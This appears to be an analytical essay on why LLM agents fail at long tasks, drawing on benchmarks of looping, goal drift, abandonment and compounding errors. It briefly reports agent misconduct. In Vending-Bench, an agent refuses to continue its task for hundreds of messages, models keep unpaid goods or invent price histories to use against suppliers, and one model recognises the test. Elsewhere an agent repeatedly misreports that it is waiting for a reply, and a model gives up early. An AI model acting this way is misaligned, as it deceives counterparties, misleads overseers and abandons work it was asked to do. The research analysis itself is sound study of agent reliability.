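The agent, logged into the chat as an administrator, opened the user management page and changed an account's name to "Alex Turner". The benchmark paper describes this as a shortcut. That description credits the agent with some cunning, as though it was still pursuing its goal and had found an improper way around an obstacle.

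*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the log and gives a less flattering description. The agent renamed the account it was using itself. It then sent its question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

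Calling the renaming a shortcut explains at most one step. Even as a shortcut it failed, because the agent could not get an answer from Alex by giving its own account Alex's name. Wang and colleagues give an explanation that fits more of the log: the agent made a bad decision to rename an account rather than search the staff directory, messaged the wrong person, wrongly believed that Alex had received the message, and never checked. This explanation doesn't settle why the agent renamed the account, and the agent may have been looking for a way around the problem.

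Goal-level prediction would probably not have anticipated the agent's behaviour, even allowing for its mistaken belief that Alex had the message. People often wait 22 minutes for a colleague to answer, but someone with that belief would probably have sent a reminder or looked for the repository elsewhere in the meantime. The log also twice contained evidence of the mistake, and under Dennett's rule the predictor should assume that the agent believed what this evidence showed. Self-reinforcing text may explain the long wait, since every report of waiting added another example to the input. Nobody has tested this explanation on the run, and a single case cannot show how common such behaviour is.

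### When is it sensible to try again?

Retrying is often the right way to pursue a goal. Websites can fail briefly and then recover, and the booking page displays a prompt to try again. A forecaster who treated every repeated action as irrational would misjudge sensible people as well as agents.

How long it stays sensible depends on what each failure reveals. In an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that the booking fault is temporary. If it is, each press has a 50% chance of working, and if it isn't, no press will ever work. By Bayes' rule, after k failed presses

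P(temporary) = 1/(1 + 2ᵏ)

and the chance that the next press works is half of that.

| Failed presses so far | Chance that the fault is temporary | Chance that the next press works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

A second or third press may be worth the small effort, but by the tenth almost anything else would be better. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, and if the site often recovers after an hour, it makes sense to wait and try later. But as long as each identical failure is evidence that the action doesn't work, an agent pursuing a goal should become less likely to repeat it after each one. If repetition in the input makes the agent more likely to repeat itself, that likelihood should rise instead. Researchers could test these opposite predictions by giving an agent records with one, three or ten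 failed presses and measuring how often it presses again.

Retrying was even less useful in the task with the lights, because the hidden rules stayed fixed throughout a run, so a failed action was bound to fail again in the same situation. An agent that didn't know this might reasonably repeat an action once to check, and the loop ratio counts such checks along with real loops. But they can hardly explain the 13 runs in which the agent kept repeating invalid actions.

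Retrying can also do harm. If a room booking succeeds but the confirmation is lost, sending the request again books the room twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action's effects in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, giving every request a unique key so that the service could recognise repeats cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. Trying a different action isn't enough either if the new plan rests on the same mistaken belief as the old one.

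## Why do agents abandon a goal that is still in front of them?

An agent can also abandon the task altogether. Suppose that after a few error pages, the booking agent opens the site's help centre to report the fault, then spends the rest of its run rewriting the report. The manager's request for a room is in its input at every step, so a goal-level predictor can't attribute the failure to missing information.

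The scaffold can keep an instruction in the model's input but can't make the model follow it. The rest of the input also influences what the model writes, and the model's training determines how much the instruction counts. A fifty-word request is half of a hundred-word input but only a thousandth of a fifty-thousand-word one.

An instruction could lose its influence in several ways. Text that favours other actions may accumulate and outweigh it. The agent may imitate its own recent actions, as it seems to when stuck in a loop. It may start on a sub-goal, such as reporting the fault, and never return to the main goal. Or it may stop early because it expects to fill its context window.

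### Emails that argue for a different goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested the effect of competing text by putting an LLM agent in charge of a simulated investment fund. Its standing instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals called for different stocks. Each simulated quarter, the agent could buy and sell stocks after receiving market data, along with news and emails that argued for the other goal, such as a message from a pension fund that needed better returns. None of these told it to change its goal, but if it switched goals, it received articles praising the change.

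Their drift score compares each run with one in which nobody applied pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. They tested four models from 2024, running each version 20 times. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions.

These scores may overstate how readily the agents abandoned their goal. A human fund manager who kept getting such emails might reasonably conclude that the employer cared about emissions too. When Arike and colleagues added instructions saying that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions, the drift almost disappeared. A goal-level forecast would have been about right with these clearer instructions but much too optimistic with the vaguer ones.

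Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with clear instructions and newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 quarters, though GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison, did. For the newer models, predicting behavior from the goal works well as long as the goal is clear and the only pressure against it comes from what other people write.

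### Returning from a sub-goal

Agents had more trouble when the task required them to change course. In another version of the test, Arike and colleagues told them to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell the high-emission stocks. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. Someone predicting their behavior from the goal alone would not expect the length of that phase to matter much, since the instruction to switch stayed the same. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new purchases followed the emissions goal in all 240 runs, including some with profit phases of more than 90,000 tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model reads). But in the hardest runs, it failed to sell some of its old stocks.

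By the end of a long profit phase, the instruction is far back in the input. To test whether this distance caused the drift, the team replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. The models then drifted much less in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

Arike and colleagues next kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings. Agents did worse afterwards when the record contained more of these strings, and the models that had drifted most before also tended to do worst here. The researchers conclude that agents drift mainly because they match patterns in their record, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The drift score is also misleading in this test, because an agent that copies the gibberish buys no stocks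 and so gets the maximum score without having taken up any other goal.

### Taking over another agent's record

If agents imitate their record, a good model should do worse when it inherits a bad one. Menon and colleagues took the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted away from profit over 30 quarters, and had each newer model continue it for ten more. They measured drift in each quarter as

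drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (R − W)/T

where R is the money in the right stocks, W the money in the wrong ones and T the total budget. When all the money is invested, this is simply the share in the wrong stocks.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had both resisted the emails and news, but now they generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. Most models varied a good deal from run to run.

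A goal-level forecaster would have expected all the models to recover, because the instruction was clear and still in the input, and a sensible manager who found the wrong stocks in the portfolio would sell them. Someone who knew that models copy their record would have expected some drift, but would not have known which models would be affected. An obvious design-level predictor is how well a model obeys its standing instructions when a user contradicts them. Menon and colleagues measured this too, but it was a poor guide to which models would drift. Qwen3-235B obeyed its standing instructions more often than any model except the two GPT-5 ones, yet it inherited the drift.

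Some of the apparent drift was probably misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the instructions explicitly counted the fund's existing stocks as part of the budget. In a harder test, models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary emissions goal for 32 quarters. Even with the explicit wording, most of them put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old ones.

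Menon and colleagues also had models continue from their own record. Each model managed the fund for profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to call for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. For the two models that kept pursuing profit, a forecaster who took the goal from the new instructions would have been wrong, while one who inferred it from the previous 15 quarters would have been right. Those two models still behaved as if they had a goal, but it was profit rather than the low emissions they had been assigned.

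Inheriting a bad record did less harm in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to go by medical need. Of the agents that took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B continued to depart noticeably from its assigned goal. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less confusing than managing a portfolio.

### Carrying on with the previous errand

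Unrelated material in the record can also distract an agent, even if it gives no reason to abandon the goal. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 web tasks into two parts. The second part depended on the first, as when a user asks for hotels near an airport and then for restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted enough records of unrelated errands to bring the input to 25,000 to 150,000 tokens, and left the browser on the last errand's page.

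GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% with no errands to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, which fits the paper's summary of a fall from 40–50% to below 10%. But o4-mini, a model that reasons before acting, only fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

Memory failure explains part of the fall, because the agent had to find details of the first part far back in its input. GPT-4.1 never got back to the right website in 72% of its attempts, and the other three models failed to do so in 40% to 48% of theirs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) attributes the failures mainly to loops and lost objectives rather than to failed retrieval. These counts neither support nor refute that, because an agent would count as never having returned whether it forgot the right site or remembered it and ignored it.

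The agents' behavior looks more like abandonment, because they usually continued with the previous task. For example, if the user wanted a map of a Six Flags park in Mexico and the previous task had been finding restaurants on Yelp, the agent tended to keep looking for restaurants. A person who had forgotten which park the user meant would look back through the record or ask. Someone predicting the agent's behavior from the goal would not expect it to search for restaurants.

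Chung and colleagues then asked each model, before every action, to summarise the parts of the record relevant to the current task. At 150,000 tokens, this modestly improved the success of three of the four models. In a few runs, the summary was relevant but the agent still carried on with the previous task. Poor retrieval can't easily explain those runs, because the scaffold had just added the summary to the input.

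The agents also ignored an instruction unrelated to memory. Their standing instructions told them not to repeat their last action and to try to break out of any loop, but GPT-4.1 and o4-mini ended more than 40% of their runs stuck in a loop.

### An agent that runs a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a much longer job, running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find wholesalers on the web, order by email, set prices, and direct a second agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. How much customers bought depended on the price, the weather and the day of the week. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record but could save notes.

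None of this is difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, while a person who did the job once, over five hours, reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Many of them failed in the same way. A supplier emailed a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods didn't arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a day would have solved the problem.

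In its worst run, Sonnet decided that the business was failing. It emailed a non-existent executive team, declared the business closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Whenever it stopped using its tools, the scaffold prompted it to continue its mission. Sonnet replied that there was no mission and was still refusing hundreds of messages later.

Some agents pursued a sub-goal instead of the original goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It spent the rest of the run demanding a refund, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In another run, Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new one, although the real problem was that it hadn't worked out how to stock the machine. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, agents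 in a travel-planning benchmark lost sight of the whole trip while working on one part of it.

o3-mini's worst run was stranger. It began announcing that it would advance to the next day without actually calling the tool that does so, and it made no tool call for about 1,300 messages. It never renounced its goal. As with the agent that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply, imitation may have kept it stuck, though nobody has tested this.

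Someone forecasting from the agent's goal, who knew that it would misread the delivery date, might have predicted a worried email to the supplier. With more than $470 left, the agent should then have checked its stock again. A belief that the business had closed could explain the rest afterwards, since the agent would then have no reason to sell anything, but nobody would have ascribed that belief in advance, and it would itself need explaining. Someone forecasting from the agent's design in early 2025 might have expected it to persist with whatever it had started, but not that it would start by closing the business.

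Agents sometimes recovered from these derailments. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure early in one run. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

### Did the agents fail because their memory was full?

When an agent's record passed 30,000 tokens, the scaffold started to cut the oldest text. If the agents failed because of this, they should have stopped selling at about that time or soon after. Backlund and Petersson compared the two dates, averaged over each model's runs:

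| Model | Day sales stopped | Day memory was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between when a model's memory fills and when it fails is only 0.167, and the paper concludes that full memory doesn't account for the failures. But that correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and it rises to 0.81 when that model is excluded. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that full memory causes failure, because a model that uses many messages per simulated day will tend to both fill its memory and fail on an earlier date.

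Relative to when their memory filled, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling the earliest. On average, Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full and Gemini stopped 86 days before. Agents can therefore derail while their whole record, including the task, is still in their input. The later failures are harder to classify because, if the scaffold eventually cut the task instructions along with the other old text, those agents had lost their goal rather than abandoned it.

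More memory didn't help either. GPT-4o mini did worse with 30,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000, and worse again with 60,000. This fits the idea that accumulated text crowds out the task, though five runs per setting is too few to be sure.

### Newer models on the same job

The best models no longer fail this way. *Vending-Bench 2*, a revised test from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

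Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year. This may be partly due to the scaffold, which now has better tools for notes and reminders, and an average over five or six runs can hide one bad run. Even so, predictions based on the failures of 2025 would have badly underestimated these agents.

Predicting from the goal works better for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, provided the forecaster takes the goal literally. Each agent is told that it will be judged only on its bank balance. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers. A forecaster who expected them to do business honestly would not have predicted either action.

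A newer model can do worse. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November. It recognised the test and suspected that suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints were traps. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The report does not establish that the model's suspicion caused its caution. If it did, the agent may have been pursuing its goal throughout, but with unusual beliefs about whom it was dealing with.

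### Stopping early

An agent might also stop early because it wrongly believes that its context window is nearly full. A goal-level forecaster who didn't know about this belief would expect the agent to continue, while one who did would expect it to hurry, since handing over part of the work is better than being cut off with nothing. The agent might also stop out of habit, if the model has learned that long records usually end in a closing summary. To tell these causes apart, researchers could give an agent the same record several times and change only how much room they say remains. If the belief is responsible, the agent should stop sooner when told it has less room.

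Agents also stop early for reasons that probably have nothing to do with running out of room. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動*, a brief Japanese news summary, describes an experiment in which Goodhart Labs asked Claude Fable 5.2 to solve hard arithmetic problems in its head. In some runs, the tool for entering answers could also serve as a calculator. The model almost never used it to cheat, so someone forecasting from the model's goal would expect the calculator to make no difference. The model gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs with the calculator available, but in only 6 of 19 without it. It also got more answers right without the calculator. Goodhart Labs interprets this as the model saving effort rather than deliberately hiding an ability. The sample is small, and the result would need repeating before anyone could use it to forecast other tasks.

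## Why do small errors grow into failed tasks?

Suppose a booking agent takes Thursday to be the 12th when it is really the 13th. It finds a free room on the 12th, books it and emails the invitees that date. The agent performs every later step competently, but each one reuses the wrong date. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make an error like this, and the harm depends largely on whether the agent catches it.

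### Success without repair

In the simplest model, a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task because the agent never repairs anything. If mistakes are independent of each other,

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds reliable, but it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The number of steps at which success falls to a level s is

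n = ln s / ln p

With p = 0.99, success falls to 80% at 22 steps and to 50% at 69 steps.

Small improvements in p therefore matter a great deal. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to 50% only at 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks understate progress, since a gain of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy can make the longest feasible task ten times longer. The paper offers the formula only as an illustration, because real agents sometimes correct their mistakes and their accuracy changes during a task.

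### Adding repair

Now suppose the agent can fix its mistakes. At each step, it spoils correct work with probability e and repairs spoiled work with probability r. In the long run the two balance. If c is the share of time that the work is in a correct state, then c × e = (1 − c) × r, which gives

c = r/(e + r)

With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 20%, the work is correct 95% of the time, however long the task. If the work starts out correct, the chance that it is correct after n steps is

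r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r is zero, this reduces to the first model. The table shows how much repair matters when the error rate is 1%.

| Repair rate per step | Correct after 100 steps | Correct after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

Halving the error rate without adding repair would raise the 100-step success rate from 37% to 61%, but the 1,000-step success rate would still be under 1%. On long tasks, even a little repair helps more than a large gain in accuracy.

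Someone who predicts an agent's behavior from its goal is in effect assuming a substantial repair rate, r. They accept that an assistant may misread a calendar, but they expect one who wants the room to notice the wrong date on the confirmation and change the booking. If the agent's real repair rate is close to zero, the forecast will be slightly too optimistic for a five-step task and far too optimistic for a 500-step one.

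A low repair rate can have several causes. Evidence of the mistake may never appear, or may appear only after the damage is permanent. The agent may see the evidence but not know how to fix the problem. Or it may see the evidence, know how to fix the problem, and carry on anyway. Only the last case contradicts the assumption that the agent acts sensibly on what it knows. Someone predicting the agent's behavior from its goals could allow for the other obstacles if they knew about them.

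### Is the risk of failure constant?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives agents software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds in 80% of them.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time could explain such results. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. With a half-life of H minutes, its success rate on tasks of t minutes is

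P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

This is the no-repair model with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the 50% horizon will be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon, regardless of how good the agent is.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. If the risk of failure per minute of task length were constant, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply 94% success on 27-minute tasks rather than 80%. Taken at face value, these figures mean the model failed short tasks more often than constant risk would predict from its results on long ones.

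Mixed difficulty could account for much of this. In an invented example, half the tasks are routine and half are awkward, and the agent has a half-life of 1,000 minutes on the routine tasks and 20 minutes on the awkward ones. The risk of failure is constant within each kind. Over the whole set, though, the success rate falls to 80% at about 14 minutes and to 50% at about 83 minutes, a ratio of nearly 6. The awkward tasks cause most of the early failures, and the routine ones keep the success rate up as tasks get longer.

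Curve fitting also affects the ratio. METR doesn't measure the two horizons separately. It fits one S-shaped curve to the results of all the tasks, which can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

Here H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/k). The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.58, whereas a ratio of 3.1 would need a k of about 1.22. A few unexpected failures on short tasks, perhaps because of a faulty test, can flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon.

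Repair could raise the ratio too, because an agent's chance of success falls less with each extra minute if it fixes its mistakes. A risk that grew during the task would lower the ratio, to about 1.8 if the risk rose in proportion to the time already spent. A ratio of 11 is therefore evidence against one constant risk for all tasks, but we can't tell from it whether agents repair their errors.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção. Longer runs failed more often overall, but they failed less often when compared with runs on tasks of similar difficulty. Gathering information and checking results distinguished the successful runs. Extra steps can evidently be useful work as well as extra chances to fail, and the formula pⁿ leaves out the useful work.

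### When old mistakes cause new ones

The formula also treats mistakes as independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning and almost no knowledge. They gave a model a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

The first models tested had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping a running total.

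Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up record in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. An earlier mistake could therefore lower the score only by making a new one more likely.

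Errors already in a model's record of the task made new ones more likely. Given a record with no errors, some very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors in the record rose, accuracy fell for both these models and smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that the models were continuing the pattern in the record. Something similar may happen when a model takes over a drifting agent's investments and keeps buying the wrong stocks.

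In these failures, the first error raises the chance of a second, so e in the repair formula is no longer constant. The cause isn't missing ability, because the same model could do the same sum when its record contained no errors. It isn't quite missing repair either, since the task gave the model no feedback that an earlier answer was wrong. A goal-level forecaster would expect the opposite pattern, if anything, because people who spot mistakes in their own work usually take more care.

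Reasoning removed the effect in the models tested. For Qwen3 models that reason before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward may have taught these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that the models may have treated each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the input. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to old answers, which fits the second explanation.

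If the second explanation is right, the fix may not work for agents that have to consult their own past work. Removing old turns from the input also helped models that don't reason, but only because the latest total was all they needed. The booking agent needs its old turns to know that it has already emailed everyone.

Asking for repair directly had mixed results. Telling models to check the previous total before each new turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and they then did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Telling a model to check its work raises r only if the model can check reliably and has room to do it.

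Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues supplied all the words at once and asked only for the final total, GPT-5 could process 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's risk of error was the same at every step, it left roughly one error uncorrected in every 9,800 steps.

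The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from more realistic tests. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, where agents research answers, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers relied on other people's notes on each failure, and an agent that repeats a failed search may be stuck in a loop for some other reason.

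### What happens when the same task gets longer?

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened existing tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories, mainly to see where GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 broke down. As tasks got longer, success in all four areas held up or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply.

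In tasks where a robot had to move coloured cubes, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 93% of the shortest tasks, then in 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. If each increase in length had added one more part as hard as the shortest task, with independent errors, success rates on the longer tasks would have been 86%, 79% and 74%. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell even faster, from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

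This is weaker evidence of errors growing than it looks, because the robot had little chance to correct anything. The model wrote its whole plan in advance, as a list of movements with exact positions, and the simulator carried it out. If a cube slipped, the model couldn't see it and change the plan. A person who had to write out every movement beforehand might also do badly. Someone who knew how this scaffold worked would have set r to zero, even if they assumed the model was pursuing its goal sensibly.

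The longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways. Stacking a third cube, for instance, requires more precise positions than moving one. The robot's results therefore reflect both a lack of ability and the lack of a chance to correct mistakes, and they can't show whether the model would have ignored its mistakes.

On the web and operating-system tasks, the agents could see the results of their actions. But Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the model would have done somewhat worse on a second attempt even if the tasks were no longer. This selection can exaggerate the initial drop in success as tasks get longer, though it is unlikely to explain a collapse at greater lengths.

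The team sorted the failures into seven types, including one they call history error accumulation. In one database example, an agent builds a table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals come out too high, even though the later steps may contain no errors of their own.

The same label evidently covers loops as well as compounding errors. In one case, a web agent found the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, which was part of what it had to report. It wrote that it would report the figure after visiting the video games page, but then kept browsing until it reached its limit of 60 steps. A language model assigned most of the labels, and the researchers compared its choices with a person's on only 40 runs, so the shares of each type are rough.

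### Mistakes that can't be undone

Some early choices do so much damage that later competence hardly helps. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such choices with questions whose answers lie several links away in a network of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent has to move from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. The researchers made sure the network always contained a route to the answer.

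They then identified traps among the possible first moves. A trap looked like one of the best moves when judged on its own, but it led somewhere from which the answer was much further away or out of reach. The team compared four ways of choosing:

- The single-step method takes whichever next move looks best.
- Beam search keeps the eight most promising partial routes but still ranks them by how good each move looked.
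- Lookahead simulates two moves ahead.
- FLARE, the team's own method, simulates several possible futures, judges each route as a whole, makes one move and then plans again.

An error here means the first departure from any of the best routes, and a recovery means the agent still reached the right answer.

| Result | Single-step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap on the first move | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
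| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced a correct first move, the methods they compared did about equally well, but all of them failed when the forced move was a trap. The first choice therefore caused most of the damage, and an agent that had taken a trap often could not recover.

The recovery figures are hard to interpret. They measure the chance of recovering at any point in the run, not the chance of repairing an error at each step. The methods also make different mistakes. A method that avoids the worst traps will tend to make errors that are easier to recover from, which may explain part of FLARE's 29.7% recovery rate.

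These results mainly concern the single-step method's inability to judge a move by what it leads to. The mathematical argument needs only two moves, one that looks better but leads to nothing and one that looks worse but leads to a reward. Any method that considers only how moves look will choose the first, however large the reward. Looking one step further ahead is enough to choose correctly.

The model may still have the ability that the agent seems to lack. In one test, LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 85.6% of the questions when it used FLARE, while the much larger GPT-4o answered 78.3% with the single-step method in the same agent framework. A forecaster would have done better to consider how the scaffold chose moves, not only how capable the model was.

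A model that writes out the consequences of several moves before choosing one is reasoning and looking ahead at the same time, so the paper's further claim that step-by-step reasoning is fundamentally different from planning is too strong. On ALFWorld, an agent trained by reward and allowed to think succeeded in 77.4% of tasks without FLARE's search, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. The experiments also used models from 2024, and newer ones may look ahead more on their own.

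### Did coding agents lack the ability or fail to repair?

Zhao and colleagues followed errors through 1,794 complete runs by coding agents, 1,184 of which failed. The agents typed commands in a terminal and read the results. The runs covered 89 tasks, three scaffolds and seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each failed run, annotators marked the error that determined the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign that something was wrong.

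Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median point of no recovery was around step 12, and the first visible sign came at around step 16. In many runs there was hardly any gap between the first two. The agent had a median of just one step in which to recover, and in 39% of the failed runs it had none. (The median gap is shorter than the five steps between the two medians because a minority of runs had very long gaps.)

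In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder. At step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository, it got an error message that it wasn't in a repository.

A goal-level forecaster might excuse the first 20 steps because the agent had little evidence of its mistake, although a careful engineer would have checked the folder's name. That excuse no longer works after step 23, because the pages existed and the agent could presumably have moved them. The annotators still put the point of no recovery at step 6, because they used "unrecoverable" to mean only that the agent didn't recover. The short recovery windows therefore partly reflect agents' failure to recover when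 recovery was still possible.

Agents often repaired their mistakes. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. If all of those runs had failed at the first error, the overall success rate would have been about 10% instead of 34%.

Successful and failed runs showed visible signs of error about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. But the agent responded to at least one such sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. This suggests that ignoring evidence matters more than never receiving it. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the annotators knew how each run had ended, and in many failed runs the first sign appeared only after recovery was no longer possible, when a response could not count.

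Zhao and colleagues attribute 32.8% of the decisive errors to missing competence. In most of these, the agent lacked some technical knowledge; in the rest, it chose a reasonable approach but couldn't carry it out. Another 9.4% had external or other causes. In the remaining 57.9%, the agent had the information it needed, or could have got it with a simple check, but didn't use it properly. It usually acted on an unverified assumption (30.7% of all decisive errors) or neglected a stated requirement (14.9%).

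Gemini 2.5 Pro made an unverified assumption when it had to create a shared folder. It used "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but got an error that sudo wasn't found. The agent then joined two commands, one to create the folder without sudo and one to create a user group with sudo, and got the same error. It concluded that it wasn't allowed to create the folder, created one elsewhere, and later checked the new folder's permissions.

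The computer runs the second of two commands joined in this way only if the first has worked, so the second error message was a sign that the folder now existed. Under Dennett's rule, we would credit the agent with knowing this, because the fact was available from its experience and relevant to its goal. But the agent spent the rest of the run trying to fix a problem that didn't exist.

Misused information isn't the same thing as missing repair. An unverified assumption explains why the error happened, which concerns e, while r depends on what the agent does afterwards. The annotators recorded that separately, by noting the main activity in each failed run after the point of no recovery:

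| Main activity | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
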